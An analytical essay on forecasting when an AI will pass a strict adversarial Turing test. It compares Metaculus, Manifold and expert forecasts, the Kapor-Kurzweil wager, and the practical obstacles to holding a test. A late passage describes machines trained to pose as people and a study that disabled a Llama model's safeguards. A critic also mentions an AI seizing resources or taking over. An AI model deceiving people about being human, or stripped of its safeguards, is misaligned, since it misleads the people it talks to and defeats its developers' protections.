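In October 2025, users gave a one in four chance that somebody would publish a qualifying pass by 9 November 2026 (the lower quartile of their forecast), although nobody seems to have been planning a test. By late October 2026, the lower quartiles from February and September 2025 had already gone by with no known pass.

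A forecast should change when its lower quartile passes without a result, though this does not refute it, since it gave a three in four chance of a later date. Suppose the probability is spread evenly between the October quartiles, and 9 November 2026 also passes without a result. A forecaster who had learnt nothing else in that year should then move the median from May 2029 to the middle of 2031, and lower the chance of a pass before 2030 from about 54% to 38%. Real forecasters have also seen a year of AI progress, which is a reason to move the date earlier.

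### The wager and the two questions on general AI

*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked Metaculus users about the Kurzweil-Kapor wager. In October 2025, 525 forecasters gave a machine an 85% chance of passing. When Manifold opened its market on a high-quality Turing test, the market's description listed Metaculus' probability for the wager as about 88%, with a median date of July 2028. That date was probably for question 11861, which would mean that the question's median had since moved ten months later.

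The two Metaculus questions on general AI have many more forecasters, about 1,800 for weakly general AI and 1,900 for the first general AI. The medians for October 2022 come from a comparison of AI forecasts by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The medians for June and October 2026 come from Metaculus' own question lists.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
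|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The forecast date for the first general AI moved more than two years earlier between June and October 2026. To count as general AI, a system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, so the forecast for Barnett's test may have moved in the same direction. If it did, its median is now earlier than May 2029. This is only a guess, because the general AI question doesn't require expert participants in the test, and a statement from the developers can settle it without a test.

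The question on weakly general AI is closer to a forecast for a mild Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the question's four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. If so, the date mostly depends on when a machine will satisfy reasonably well-informed judges in conversations much shorter than two hours.

In the October 2026 copy, the lower quartile for weakly general AI is 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy. The forecast therefore put at least a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some users may have left old forecasts in place. Others may believe that a system already meets the criteria and that Metaculus will recognise this later. The same problem could affect the early part of the forecast for question 11861, so its lower quartile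 deserves less trust than its median.

Metaculus also had a small question on how long general AI would take to arrive after a machine passed the silver Turing test, the one used for weakly general AI. In October 2025 its 41 forecasters gave a median of 1.33 years. The medians of the two larger questions were more than three years apart in October 2026, and further apart in June. The forecasts come from different dates, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, but a gap this large suggests that the two groups of forecasters had rather different expectations.

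### Earlier forecasts

Forecasters in 2022 and early 2023 expected much later dates than these. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. One question was when a system would first be able to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn an old Atari game quickly.

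The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered this question. The system has to pass the Turing test and do three other things, so these dates are later than the same people would have given for the Turing test alone. One team wrote that if language models kept improving at their recent rate, they might meet the Turing test requirement within a decade.

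The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is unsurprising that forecasts made since then give earlier dates. The superforecasters earned their good record on shorter-term questions, so that record is weak evidence that they can predict the date of an event decades away.

In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave a 31% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% of the population in knowledge who could also consult experts. The pass mark was a little stricter than Barnett's, because at least half of the judges had to rate the machine as more human than a third of the confederates, while Barnett required only a fifth.

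Eight members took part, and their estimates of the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2034 to 2060. They thought the 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, so their forecast included obstacles to building the machine that are unrelated to how hard it is to imitate a person.

### Why Manifold's expected year is not a median

Manifold's market on a high-quality Turing test gives an "expected" year for a pass, which was 2031 in April 2025. Two copies from 7 March 2026 show 2036 and 2038, and by 9 May 2026 the year had reached 2046. Taken at face value, these figures mean that traders' expected date moved 15 years later in 13 months.

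Manifold calculates the expected year as a mean, multiplying each year by the probability traders give it and adding the results. The last option, 2049, also covers every later date. Suppose traders put 60% on 2028 and 40% on 2049 or later. The median is 2028, because more than half the probability is on that year, but the mean is 0.6 × 2028 + 0.4 × 2049, or about 2036. A large group of doubters can therefore pull the expected year far beyond the date most traders predict.

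One user noticed this when the page showed 2031 even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. The effect is smaller in Samotsvety's forecast, where the mean of its members' eight 50% dates is 2041 but the median is 2038, because two members gave much later years than the rest.

The cap at 2049 also makes the expected year hard to interpret as a mean, because a forecast of 2150, or of never, counts the same as a forecast of 2049. Raising the cap to 2100 would make the expected year much later even if no forecaster changed their mind.

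None of this explains the 2046 figure. If half of the probability were on years before 2040, the mean could be no later than about 2045, even with the other half all on the last option. A mean of 2046 therefore implies that the median is also in the 2040s and that at most about a fifth of the probability is on years before 2030.

The technology is unlikely to have looked so much worse in May 2026 than a year earlier. The market's wording should favour an early date, because the market resolves to the year in which a system capable of passing exists, whether or not anyone has held a test. Traders may have decided that nobody would be able to prove such a capability, or the prices may be unreliable. Manifold uses play money, two copies from the same day differ by two years, and a trader who thinks the last option is overpriced may wait a long time to profit from it. The May figure is therefore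 a poor reason to revise a forecast of when a strict test will be passed.

### The ability and the published result

Question 11861 does not ask when a machine will be able to pass. It resolves on the date when somebody publishes a credible report of a qualifying pass. For this to happen before a given date, a capable machine must exist, somebody must hold a proper test and publish the result, and Metaculus must accept it. The probability is therefore the product

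P(machine is capable) × P(somebody holds and publishes a test, if it is capable) × P(Metaculus accepts the result, if the machine passes).

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a capable machine will exist before 2030. If it does, she thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will test it properly before that year, and she has no doubt that Metaculus would accept a pass. Her probability for the question should be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If she thinks Metaculus has a 10% chance of rejecting the result, it falls to about 0.41. Either way, her median date for the question is 2030 or later, even though she expects a capable machine before then.

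A qualifying test could come long after a machine is able to pass it. If there is a 30% chance each year that somebody will organise one, the typical wait is about two years. If the chance is 10%, the wait is typically between six and seven years. A median forecast of May 2029 therefore doesn't show when the forecaster expects machines to be good enough. They might expect the ability in 2027 and a delay before the test, or the ability in 2029 and an immediate test.

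A machine usually has to be capable before it can pass, so the chance that a capable machine exists by a given date should be at least as high as the chance that the question resolves by then. But Barnett's pass mark is lenient, and a weak machine facing a small panel could pass by luck. Someone who expects badly designed tests might therefore think the question is more likely to resolve by an early date than a capable machine is to exist by then.

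### Why the wager gets a higher probability

The October 2025 forecast for question 11861 gives about a 54% chance of a pass before 2030, assuming the probability is spread evenly between its quartiles. Metaculus users gave the wager 85%. The difference seems odd at first, because Barnett's pass mark in question 11861 is easier to meet, which should make a pass more likely.

The most obvious explanation is that the wager has an organiser. *A Wager on the Turing Test* provides for a final session in 2029. If the forecaster in the illustration thinks that the session is 95% likely to happen and that a capable machine would pass, her probability for the wager is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Her probability for Barnett's question is still 0.45, although her opinion of the machine is the same. These invented numbers are close to the real forecasts, yet they assume no disagreement about AI.

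Other differences may contribute, such as the wager's three possible sessions and its lack of a requirement for expert judges. The two questions also have different forecasters, and the one on the wager has been open since May 2020.

But 85% is hard to justify from the wager's scoring rules. A perfect imitator would meet the ranking condition in only about 56% of trials. If a single trial decides the bet, multiplying the forecaster's 86% by 56% gives about 48%. If the committee lets a machine win by passing any one of three trials, the 56% could rise to 92%, and the result to about 79%. Reaching 85% would require something else, such as extra sessions, near certainty about the machine, or judges who find it more human than real people, as they did with GPT-4.5 in short games.

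Manifold's traders were less confident about the same wager, giving Kurzweil a 60% chance in July 2025. By November, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed a closely related market, on whether AI would pass by the end of 2029, at 52%. Both figures reflect traders' guesses about how the committee and the foundation will behave, as well as what machines will be able to do. Given the scoring rules, they look more reasonable than Metaculus' 85%.

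Kapor or Kurzweil could also settle the wager without a test by conceding. Kapor might concede because he thinks machines are clever enough, or Kurzweil because nobody has trained one to lie well enough to pass. A Manifold user thought a concession was the best chance of resolving any of these markets, and joked about the chaos it would cause. A market that pays out when the foundation announces a winner could resolve after a concession, but a question about whether an AI completed the test might not count it as a pass.

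### Who would hold the test?

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to running a strict test. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, an online post, reports finding no written procedure for an adversarial Turing test and drafts one, at an estimated cost of $25,000 to $30,000 per run. At least 30 judges would compare written answers from panels of three people and one machine. They would also see some panels made up entirely of people, to measure how often they suspect a machine when there is none.

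This experiment would be useful, but it would not settle Barnett's question. The judges are educated members of the public, not experts on AI. A few interrogators write the questions in advance, so the judges can't follow up on a strange answer. Another AI evens out the style of every answer before the judges see it, which removes clues that Barnett's judges could use. Adding experts and live conversations would cost more, but probably not more than a university or foundation could pay.

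A lack of interest may be a bigger problem. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an article from a University of Cambridge research centre, reports that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. It also describes a proposal in the journal *Science* to stop asking whether AI can imitate or replace a person. Developers who share this view have little reason to pay for a strict test.

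On the other hand, researchers have run many Turing tests since 2023, and several teams published new ones in 2026. A team like Jones and Bergen's would only need to combine the longer tests and expert judges they listed as future work, and also recruit expert confederates. This makes a qualifying test in the next few years quite plausible, though far less certain than if one were already scheduled.

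The organisers would also need a machine that will pose as a person. Companies train their chatbots to be honest about being AI and to refuse dangerous requests, and a judge can use both behaviours to identify the machine. One forum commenter suggested asking how to make chemical weapons. A commercial model may answer with a stiff lecture about its principles, while a person would more likely say they have no idea or ask why the judge wants to know.

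Prompting solves part of this problem, since GPT-4.5 played a human character when asked. Researchers can also modify a model whose parameters are public, as Zhang and colleagues did when they disabled a Llama model's safeguards. They usually cannot do this with a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The strongest model might therefore fail because of the way it was trained to behave, or never be entered, while the organisers test a weaker model that they can modify. Forecasters who expect developers to keep control of their best models should expect the test to be passed well after a model first has the ability to pass it.

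### How much the forecasts are worth

A forecast from 175 people has some value, and its main weakness is that it may be out of date, rather than the number of forecasters alone. Only four people joined question 11861 between February and October 2025, and the total does not show how many of the others had recently reconsidered their forecasts. Far more people follow the questions on general AI, so those forecasts probably reflect new information sooner.

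A more serious weakness is that nobody can check how good these users are at this kind of question. No strict Turing test question has resolved with a pass, so there is no record of whether forecasters tend to be early or late. The most similar question that has resolved, on the Loebner Prize's silver medal, had only five forecasters, too few to show whether such forecasts are reliable.

Large changes in the forecasts are another reason for caution. Between October 2022 and October 2026, Metaculus' date for the first general AI moved from 2040 to 2030. Good forecasters should respond quickly to new evidence, but a forecast that can move by two years in four months cannot be relied on to the nearest month, or even year.

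Agreement between forecasts may also be misleading, because forecasters read each other and may start from the same number. In the 2022 tournament, one team wrote that it might be wise to defer to people who had thought hard about the subject, and gave Kurzweil and the Metaculus community as examples. The description of Manifold's market includes Metaculus' figures.

Critics have also asked whether forecasters base their dates on a question's written rules. A user who reads only the title may instead give a date for human-level AI in general. One critic pointed out that a single awkward condition in the general AI questions should make a large difference to the forecast. For example, the question on weakly general AI requires a system whose training data included fewer than ten past college entrance exams. Modern models have probably been trained on many more, and companies rarely publish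 what they train on, so anyone who takes the condition literally should expect a long wait. Another critic thought that if forecasters interpret a question differently, their combined forecast doesn't really predict anything.

That last conclusion goes too far. If half the users forecast the published test and the other half forecast the underlying ability, the combined date still contains information about both. There is also some evidence that users notice the rules. They did not move their forecast for question 11861 earlier after GPT-4.5's short tests, and they gave the wager, which had a scheduled session, much better odds than Barnett's test. A defender of Metaculus said that most of its users are used to checking how a question's wording differs from its intention. This is plausible for regular users, but the forecast for the question gave a 25% chance of a pass within a year when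 there was no sign that anyone would hold the test, which suggests that some users paid more attention to what the machines could do than to whether the test would be organised.

### Whether the test tracks what matters

Many people who follow these forecasts care less about imitation than about when AI will change the economy or become dangerous. After Samotsvety published its forecasts, a reader called the adversarial Turing test an odd thing to forecast. Judges might still be able to identify a machine long after it had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. A machine could also pass but have little economic effect, because of regulation or because it cost more than human workers. A machine that passed would not threaten humanity's survival if it had no aims of its own or lacked the power to overcome human resistance.

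The reader suggested forecasting those outcomes directly, through economic growth, the risk of catastrophe, or the first year in which world energy consumption is more than 30% higher than in any earlier year. The last measure would show a huge expansion of industry even if AI had seized the resources and the human economy had collapsed.

Samotsvety largely agreed with the criticism. It had warned alongside its definition that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after its abilities and economic value had become very high. The group had therefore told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit", so that odd cases about imitation would not determine the forecast. This makes the forecast more relevant to general ability but harder to score. If a machine could do every office job in 2032 but experts could still recognise its prose, two of the group's members might disagree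 about whether AGI had arrived.

The reader accepted the reply only in part, and answered that people treat AGI too much as a single thing. An AI that is excellent at language but poor at robotics brings different benefits and risks from one with the opposite strengths, and a single date cannot describe the arrival of both. Other critics add that the tasks in the questions on general AI are short, so a system might complete all of them and still be unable to replace an office worker, whose projects last for weeks.

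Defenders of these questions can reply that the alternatives also have flaws. Economic growth responds slowly to new technology and misses much of its value. GDP counts little of Wikipedia's usefulness, for example. Nobody can collect on a correct forecast of human extinction. Questions about AI that improves AI are closer to what worries many people, but are hard to write. One Metaculus question asks when an AI could build a programming system that can write speech recognition software from scratch. Some users argued that existing models already met the condition because they could copy a standard design and train it on public data, although this would not lead to better AI.

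The defenders also point out that the questions on general AI require a single system to meet all the criteria. Developers could perhaps train one model for four narrow tasks, but nobody seems to be doing so, and a model that managed all four without such training would probably be good at many other tasks. This defence is weaker for Barnett's test, which has no other criteria alongside it. There, it depends on judges setting a wide range of difficult tasks during the two hours, as Barnett intended, instead of looking only for suspicious turns of phrase.

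The most persuasive defence is that when a question's rules are public, critics can find its faults and correct for them. Someone who thinks a test will take three years to organise can subtract those years from the forecast. They couldn't make that correction to a forecast made without a definition of AGI. Metaculus could make the correction easier by asking separately whether anyone will hold a qualifying test before 2030, and whether an AI will pass if someone does.
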